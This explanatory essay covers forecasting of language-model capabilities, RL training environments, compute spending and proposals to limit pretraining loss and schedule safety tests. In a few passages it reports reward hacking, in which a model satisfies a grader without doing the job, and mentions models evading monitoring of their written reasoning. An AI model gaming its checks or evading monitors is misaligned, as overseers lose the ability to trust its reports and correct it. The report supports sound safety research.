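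The first step, predicting a model's loss, can be very accurate. Delphi is a family of open models that the Marin project built to study scaling. According to Marin's page for one of these models, *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a forecast registered in advance was within 0.2% of the largest model's loss and used 1/300 of the computation needed to train that model. Accuracy also depends on the choice of formula. *Meta Models* (2026) reports that a standard scaling law fitted to 81 small Delphi runs missed the losses of seven larger runs by 0.149 nats on average, while the Delphi team's own forecast missed by 0.018.

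The second step is less reliable. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a version in which the small models use about 1% of the target's training compute. It predicted accuracy to within two points on four multiple-choice tasks, but was off by an average of 6.9 points on four others.

The forecast can fail completely if no small model has begun to improve. As an example, we can compare two curves for a four-option test with b = −20, one with its midpoint at a loss of 2.0 and the other at 1.8.

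| Loss | Score, midpoint 2.0 | Score, midpoint 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 2.3 | 25.2% | 25.0% |
| 1.9 | 91% | 34% |

If the small models have losses of 2.4 and 2.3, the two curves differ by at most 0.2 points, which is too little to detect even with MMLU's 14,042 questions. For a model with a loss of 1.9, they differ by 57 points. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example, using a curve fitted directly to model size. Based on the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, the curve predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score nearly 100% on AIME problems, but the model scored 12%.

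Combined scores are easier to forecast than scores on single tasks, because jumps on separate tasks partly average out. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* found that forecasts of combined scores were off by six percentage points on average for models with ten times as much computation as those the forecasts were based on. Steep rises in combined scores were still hard to predict from weak models alone.

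Average loss may also be too crude a measure, since a change in one ability barely affects it. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore trains a small network to predict task scores from the losses on individual tokens and the model's earlier scores. The relation between loss and ability can also change with the training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which loss corresponded to ability across different sizes, architectures and even tokenizers, as long as the pretraining data stayed the same. A developer who changes the data for the next model therefore can't rely on the relation measured in earlier models.

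### How often task scores follow a trend

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. They called a task predictable if its score closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, met this standard. On the others, scores fell with scale, changed direction, fluctuated too much, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose suddenly.

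The standard is strict because an S-shaped rise counts as a failure, even though the two-step method can sometimes fit one. The models were also small, with at most 6.9 billion parameters, so some tasks may have been too hard for them.

More worryingly, the same task could follow a trend in one set of experiments and not in another. On Commonsense QA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, one group's models improved smoothly while another's improved and then got worse. The groups shared some training data but differed in details such as the number of answer options. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, one set of models showed no trend because their losses were too close together. Lourie and colleagues advise researchers to check for a trend in their own setup before relying on one.

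Some researchers predict scores directly from computation, without using the loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that accuracy often follows a simple power law under controlled conditions. But this works only once scores on a task are above chance, so it does not help predict the start of a sudden gain.

### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

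In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain that multiple-choice results are hard to forecast because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. They use the example of a model that gives the right option a probability of 40%. The model answers correctly if it divides the other 60% equally among three wrong options, but incorrectly if it gives one of them more than 40%.

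The same problem can make a steadily improving model family look erratic. Here are three invented models answering one question.

| Model | Right option | Wrong options | Right option's share of the four | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4% | 3%, 2%, 1% | 40% | correct |
| Medium | 10% | 20%, 5%, 5% | 25% | wrong |
| Large | 30% | 15%, 10%, 5% | 50% | correct |

The probabilities add up to less than 100% because a model also gives some probability to text other than the options. The right option's probability rises with every step in size, and a scaling law might predict it exactly. But that prediction would not reveal the medium model's mistake, which happens because the probability of one wrong option rises faster.

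The 2024 study measured the effect in five model families on 12 benchmarks. For each question, the team correlated each family's scores with pretraining computation. On ARC Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the logarithm of the right answer's probability, but for only about 40% when the score was that probability as a share of the total for all the options. Accuracy tracked computation even less well.

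The Brier score did not restore predictability, because it is calculated from the same shares. A continuous metric can therefore make a jump look smooth without making the score easy to forecast.

Averaging over many questions does not remove the problem either, because shifts in probability between wrong options do not cancel out. Such a shift changes the answer only if one of those options was a close rival to the right one. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question. Right and wrong options tend to become more likely together as models grow, which might help. But for any given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. They did not test whether such forecasts work.

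### Counting rare successes

When the model writes its own answer, researchers can look for progress in tiny success rates. Hu and colleagues also use their repeated-sampling method, PassUntil, to make forecasts. If the loss on the answer follows a power law, the negative logarithm of the success rate shrinks by the same factor each time the model doubles in size.

For example, suppose researchers let three models attempt a problem until each has succeeded twice.

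| Parameters | Attempts needed | Success rate | −ln(success rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 44,000 | 0.0045% | 10.0 |
| 500 million | 6,000 | 0.033% | 8.0 |
| 1 billion | 1,200 | 0.17% | 6.4 |
| 16 billion (forecast) | | 7.3% | 2.6 |

Each doubling multiplies the last column by 0.8. Four more doublings lower it from 6.4 to 2.6, which corresponds to a success rate of 7.3%.

Hu and colleagues used models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the results of one with 2.4 billion. Their best forecast was for HumanEval, where they predicted a success rate of 5.987% and the model achieved 5.990%. Their other three forecasts had relative errors of 1.7%, 2.9% and 19%. They fitted a separate curve to each problem because performance improves at different rates on easy and hard problems. A single curve for the whole HumanEval test predicted 6.55%. For problems that small models hardly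 ever solved, they also used the loss on the correct answer.

These forecasts did not reach far ahead. The team increased the training data in proportion to model size, so the target model used only about 2.6 times as much computation as the largest model in the fit. The method also fails on tasks where progress speeds up with size, as it did on five of the eight odd-pattern tasks. The team warns that a curve fitted to early progress can fail if another mechanism takes over in larger models.

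Cost is another obstacle. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at a UK AI Security Institute cyber range costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model. At that price, detecting a success rate of one in 10,000 would cost tens of millions of dollars.

### Fine-tuning small models on the task

Training a model on a task lowers the scale at which its score leaves chance level. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, turn this into a forecast. They describe a model's scale by its pretraining loss and assume that the score stays flat until the loss falls below a threshold E:

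score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

The team fine-tunes checkpoints of a small model on different amounts of task data. With more data, the score begins to rise at a higher loss, meaning in a weaker model. They fit this shift with

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of training examples and k, α and C are constants. To predict when an ordinary model will acquire the ability, they set D to the few worked examples that it would see in its prompt. For instance, if the threshold is 2.3 with 8,000 examples and 2.2 with 1,000, and α is 1, the formula gives about 1.95 for five examples.

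The team tested the method on OpenLLaMA, an open model family. They fitted the formula to 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, almost all of which performed at chance level without fine-tuning. They then checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the actual one. The team also removed the most capable small checkpoints to see how early the method would still work.

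| Benchmark | How far ahead the forecast worked, in computation |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

Even the best result falls far short of the thousandfold reach of OpenAI's HumanEval forecast, but the small models here had not yet begun to improve. An error of 0.1 nats can also be large in practice. The team predicted that LLaMA 2 would begin to solve APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, at a loss 0.15 nats below that of its 70-billion-parameter version. Reaching that loss would take a model with about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this forecast because Meta had not trained a LLaMA 2 model that large.

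The team does not know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or only brings out an ability it already has. They also expect the method to be less effective for agents, which have to combine many skills, because a short round of fine-tuning may not teach a small model all of them.

### Giving small models hints

The newest method makes the test easier instead of training the model. Van Adrichem and colleagues give the model part of a worked solution, either its beginning or the whole solution with some words hidden. They can vary the amount of help continuously, from none to the full solution. Scores rose smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that scored near zero without it.

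More help had much the same effect as a larger model, so the team fitted one formula to both:

score = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(β₁ × log C + β₂ × H + β₃))

H is the amount of help, C is the computation or number of parameters, F is the floor, and A and B are the upper and lower ends of the S-curve. Testing small models with hints shows how steeply the curve rises and where it levels off. Setting H to zero then gives a forecast for a larger model without hints.

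Across GSM8K, AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the median forecasting error fell from 21 percentage points with an ordinary curve to 4.3 with hints. In the Qwen2.5 example, hints cut the error from 88 points to 3. The comparison favours hints somewhat because the team reported cases in which some models scored zero and others did not, though those are also the cases in which people most need a forecast.

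The longest-range forecast used a third kind of hint, in which a stronger model that has seen the solution helps choose each token. The team used Delphi models with at most a thousandth of the target model's computation to predict the target's GSM8K score, and came within 3 percentage points of the actual 25.9%.

That accuracy depended on training several copies of the small models with different random seeds. With only one seed per size, the average error over a range of forecasts rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. The stronger model also had to split text into tokens the same way as the models under test. Forecasts more than ten times ahead were substantially off with the two simpler kinds of hint. One kind gave forecasts that were too high and the other gave forecasts that were too low, and averaging the two helped. All three methods need a correct worked solution to every problem.

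### Warnings during training

A developer can also watch a training run for signs that an ability is about to appear. Baherwani and colleagues found that abilities can emerge at different times in otherwise identical runs, so a forecast based only on model size and data would miss this variation.

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested an early warning sign for induction heads, which depend on an earlier head that copies information about the previous token. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an invented language, changing only the random seed. The models learned to copy repeated sequences at different times, between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The earlier head typically formed 975 steps before a model learned to copy, and its timing predicted the order in which the models learned almost perfectly. A drop in training loss predicted the order equally well but gave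 only about 50 steps' warning.

Howe then applied the rule to new runs without changing it. For each run, the rule predicted a 300-step window for the gain. The prediction was correct for all ten runs of a wider model and for nine of ten runs in a different invented language.

The rule failed in a language where attending to the previous token was useful for another reason, raising a false alarm in all ten runs where Howe had prevented the model from learning to copy. The false alarms disappeared when the rule also required a slight improvement in copying. The length of the warning also depended on the training settings, and more than doubled when Howe halved the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. A developer could use this method only for an ability whose mechanism researchers already understand, which rules out nearly all the abilities of frontier models.

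### When will an ability be usable?

Existing methods predict a given model's test score, or the training step at which an ability appears. Users and governments usually want to know when AI systems will be able to do a certain kind of work. That date also depends on when developers train larger models, how they change the data and what tools they add.

Cotra's January forecast of a 24-hour time horizon on METR's tasks by the end of 2026 shows how quickly a forecast can go out of date. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by December. Cotra predicted somewhat more because progress might have sped up recently, and put the 80th percentile at about 40 hours.

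In February, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at only half of the 24 hours forecast for the end of the year, but ten months remained. On March 5, Cotra guessed instead that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

Much of the difficulty was in choosing which past trend to extend. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4.8 hours in late November 2025. If the horizon doubled every 210 days, the historical rate, it would reach 18 hours by the end of 2026. If it doubled every 135 days, the 2025 rate, it would reach 38 hours. By November 2026, the best models could finish tasks of about 40 hours, a work week. That matches Cotra's original 80th percentile and is well short of the March guess, although tasks this long are hard to measure.

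When ability grows rapidly, a large error in predicting its level can mean only a small error in predicting the date. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a forecast of half the true horizon is only 3.6 months late.

A larger problem is that a single trend cannot predict when models will be able to do each kind of work. For example, agents wrote a C compiler when METR's time horizon was still far shorter than the time a person would need to write one. A change in training can also break a trend. A curve fitted to NVIDIA's models before the company trained them on edit histories would have predicted almost no progress at reconstructing files.

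### Abilities that nobody thought to test

None of these methods can predict an ability that nobody has thought of, because each starts from a particular task. PassUntil needs a way to check answers, fine-tuning needs training examples, hints need worked solutions, and Howe's method needs a known mechanism.

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text overall, but it does not show which abilities the model has. In the earlier example, learning arithmetic lowered the loss by about 0.000007 nats. For a model with a loss of 2 nats, a forecast accurate to within 0.2% could be off by 0.004 nats, more than 500 times as much. Even a forecast that accurate could not show that such an ability was about to appear.

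Developers can at least widen the range of tasks they test. van Adrichem and colleagues suggest adapting hints to agents by replaying part of a successful attempt and letting a weaker model finish it, which could give early information about dangerous abilities. They have not tried this on safety tests. The method would require someone to complete each dangerous task first, so developers could use it to anticipate attacks that people already know how to carry out, but not new ones a model might invent.

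## How do these findings shape what developers train for?

Nobody can reliably forecast when pretraining will produce a particular ability, but developers can often get it sooner by training for it. Better pretraining improves many abilities at once, including some that nobody planned, but it is slow and expensive. Targeted training is faster, but developers have to decide which abilities matter and build tasks that train them.

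Pretraining and reinforcement learning make each other more useful. Reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, and better pretraining makes those first successes more likely. Reinforcement learning has had most of the attention, but Raschka expects the big developers to keep investing in pretraining. He thinks some gains will come from dull decisions such as how much code to include in the training data. Such decisions give pretraining a focus too, though a broader one than reinforcement learning has.

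### Where the computing power goes

Anthropic's spending is unusually well documented because the company has filed to go public. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts its computing bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, with most going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports for Epoch AI that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. Cuofano (2026), in *The Economics of Reinforcement Learning*, reports that OpenAI projected $19 billion for research computing in 2026.

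These totals don't separate pretraining from reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, some of them far fewer. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million, a small fraction of Anthropic's research bill. Much of the rest presumably goes to experiments, generated data and models the company never releases.

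McCandlish credits many recent gains to better algorithms and concludes that regulators should not rely on the size of a training run alone. Anthropic once supported a threshold of 10²⁶ operations as a starting point for California's AI safety law, SB 53. Since June it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers, which would cover more of its own models.

Anthropic estimated that safety research used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development during one week in July 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The company calls this a cautious estimate because it leaves out work that improves both safety and capability, and adds that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model.

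### The market for training environments

Developers build some of their training environments and buy others. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, counted more than 35 companies that sell environments. Some environments copy the interface of a website such as DoorDash so that an agent can practise ordering food. A copy often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI bought hundreds of them to develop ChatGPT Agent. At that price, 300 copies would cost $6 million, very little compared with OpenAI's computing budget. The sellers have begun to merge. In July 2026 the data company Mercor bought the environment maker Deeptune (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*).

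Estimates of total spending on reinforcement learning environments differ widely. For *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, published by Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment companies and AI developers. They cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Wing's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimates that Anthropic was spending only tens of millions of dollars a year. That estimate covers purchases from sellers of coding and computer-use environments, and Wing says the contracts were growing rapidly, so a large plan and much smaller early purchases could both be real.

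Estimates for broader categories of spending are larger. 许's *SemiAnalysis最新对谈* reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that developers' data budgets will exceed $10 billion in 2026, with the best software-engineering tasks selling for five-figure sums each. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. Some of that money buys environments, but nobody has published a separate figure.

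Even $1 billion spent on environments would be only about 5% of what Anthropic spent on computing in the first nine months of 2026. But the purchase price understates how much environments matter, because a developer also pays for computing each time a model practises in one. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* predicts that developers will spend more on each task as they spend more on running it. If thousands of attempts at a task cost $10,000 in computing, it makes little sense to save a few hundred dollars by using a badly built task. The company expects future tasks to include running a mock online shop and debugging a large software system under realistic load.

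### Why checkable work comes first

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every attempt, and R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts. At ten minutes per answer, expert grading would take about 880,000 hours, or more than 400 working years. A program can compare a number with the correct answer, or run a test suite, at almost no cost.

Developers therefore trained for mathematics and coding first, and coding was also what customers were paying for. According to 许, SemiAnalysis estimates that coding brings in more than 70% of frontier developers' revenue from API access to their models. Barber and Denain found that office work was the next area of growth, with models practising how to navigate the sales software Salesforce, file reports and edit spreadsheets. This work often leaves a record that a program can inspect, such as a changed entry in a database. By April 2026, OpenAI was also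 trying to extend reinforcement learning to longer tasks that are harder to verify. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, discusses this in an interview transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*.

An automatic check measures only what its author thought to check. A leading concern among Barber and Denain's interviewees was reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the grader without doing the job. Preventing it takes many rounds of revision, which makes it hard to produce many environments without losing quality.

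The likely result is uneven abilities. Epoch AI found that progress has sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, and models are still weak on METR's judgment tasks. A jump in programming ability is no reason to expect an equal jump in deciding which programs are worth writing.

### A general factor and a "Claude" factor

If developers choose different abilities to train, their models should differ in consistent ways. Epoch AI tested this in *Benchmark scores = general capability + Claudiness* (2025) with principal component analysis, a method that looks for a few underlying numbers that account for most of the differences in a large table of scores. With two such numbers, a model's score on a benchmark is approximately

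score = average + a × G + b × S

where G and S describe the model, and a and b describe the benchmark. G, the number that accounts for the most variation, works as a measure of general capability, so a model with a high G tends to do well on everything. S accounts for as much as possible of what remains. Claude models had high values of S, which went with strength on agentic tasks and weakness on vision and mathematics. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness".

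Two models with the same G can therefore be good at different things. Training focus is an obvious explanation, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents. The pattern may not last, as Mythos Preview's near-perfect Olympiad score suggests mathematics is no longer much of a weakness for Anthropic's models.

The general factor could reflect a single underlying ability that better pretraining improves. But scores in mathematics, coding and office work would also rise together if every developer added training in all three at the same time, even if the skills had nothing in common. Correlations among released models cannot show which explanation is right. A developer could distinguish them by training copies of one base model on different kinds of task and testing each copy on the kinds it wasn't trained on.

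### Do the skills add up to a general one?

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, sees the market for training environments as evidence that models lack general skill. In *Thoughts on AI progress* (2025), he points out that developers pay to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel, whereas people don't rehearse every piece of software they might need before starting a job. Patel argues that if models will soon learn at work as people do, most of this training is pointless, and if they won't, human-level general AI is not close. Much of a person's job consists of small tasks specific to one workplace, and nobody will build an environment for each of them.

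The opposing view is that practice on enough different tasks teaches a model how to approach new ones. Barber and Denain quote the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote in a review of 2025 that models trained on a wide range of checkable tasks "spontaneously develop strategies" that look like reasoning. Some of these strategies, such as breaking a problem into parts, are useful in more than one subject.

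The experiments support a limited version of this view. After training with invented tools, DeepSeek's model did better on tests with tools it had never seen, and Qwen3-32B improved on healthcare tasks without training on medical ones. But models in the OMEGA experiments that learned pairs of mathematical skills separately almost always failed to combine them. These results also do not address Patel's main point, which is about learning after release, because a model that can transfer a skill to a new tool can still lose everything it learned about a workplace when the conversation ends.

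Rising spending on training environments also doesn't show whether training builds general ability or only separate skills. Developers would buy more environments if every skill needed its own training, but also if each new environment improved many skills at once. A better test would leave a whole occupation out of training. If a model trained on software, finance and customer service did nearly as well at legal work as one that had also practised legal work, its training would have produced general ability.

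### A common limit on pretraining loss

The same disagreement affects proposals to slow AI development. Pachocki thinks that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, which would make pretraining loss a natural measure to limit. Under the proposal quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), developers would agree on a limit based on loss and other measurements, and would not train past it until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. Developers could then agree on further limits.

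Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when losses on OpenAI's test set fall to about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be or whether anyone is testing for them. One recent OpenAI model has a loss of 0.76. At the rate Cotra and Denain fitted to the losses since February, reaching that range from 0.76 would take four and a half to six months.

With a limit on loss, nobody needs to guess which capability will appear next, but it is hard to decide where to set the limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety writer quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

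Comparisons between companies also need to account for how their models split text into tokens. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models produce many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If a model with a loss of 0.91 per token split the same file into 30% more tokens, its loss per token would fall to 0.70, within Pachocki's range, even though it predicted the file no better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the difference, and OpenAI employees replied that this adjustment would be easy.

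### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed the proposal but objected to using loss as the main limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) reports his examples. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but a lower score, 137 compared with 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

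A company could also get around the limit by changing its training in a way that raises the model's loss without making it less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite loss, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones. Some changes that raise loss, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, could also be honest research.

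Kaplan's third objection is that if companies are not allowed to improve pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks could carry a greater risk of producing models that act against human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A model that earns rewards by exploiting a faulty check may learn to look for similar opportunities elsewhere. The objection is strongest if reinforcement learning can greatly improve existing base models. Larsen and colleagues consider it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's base models into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build better systems despite the limit on pretraining.

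They also warn that a limit can lead to a sudden gain when it ends. If research continues under the limit, the first full training run afterwards can use all the accumulated improvements at once. gw explains OpenAI's steep improvement in 2026 in a similar way. Larsen and colleagues would restrict research on pretraining methods as well. They still favour the proposal as it stands, since even a temporary delay gives more time and companies could amend a flawed standard later.

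Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Measuring overall capability would capture the gain from GPT-4o to o1, which loss does not show. But it would have the same problems as benchmark indexes, which depend on the choice of tests and on how much each developer has trained its models for them.

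### When to test again

Companies already have rules for deciding when a model needs new safety tests. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a safety framework names dangerous capabilities in advance, such as the ability to help people who have basic technical training build biological weapons. It also sets out how and when the company will test for them, and how the results affect development and release.

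The early frameworks tied testing to scale and time. Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy called for a full assessment when a model's improvement matched what a fourfold increase in effective computation would bring, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Effective computation counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. Under its May 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective computation and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

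A rule that bases testing on computation works best when abilities rise smoothly with scale. Targeted data can break that connection, as edit histories did for NVIDIA's model. The time-based rule is meant to catch such changes, but an interval that was safe in 2024 may now be too long. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six. A company that tests twice a year would then have to act when a model is at about a third of the dangerous level, and that margin would be too small if growth sped up.

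A company can respond by testing more checkpoints and by using tests that give partial credit, such as counting the steps a model completes in a simulated attack. It can't repeat every test that often, because some require recruiting and supervising people, which takes far longer than running a program. For example, Frontier Model Forum describes assessments in which novices carry out the main steps of a simulated biological attack with or without a model's help. A developer can practically run quick automatic tests often and start the slower assessment when their scores change, or when it adds training data closely related to a dangerous ability.

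The computing budget of a safety test matters as much as its date. According to Web Directions' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*, a summary of an interview with the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, safety policies often don't specify how much computing a model may use in a test for dangerous capabilities. A model could fail at a dangerous task on a small budget, be judged safe, and then succeed on a larger one. Brown's example of an unexplored ability comes from GPT-5.5, which disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, when it had enough computing and the right supporting software. Such an ability can be discovered months after training ends, so a company that retests only when it changes the model would miss it.
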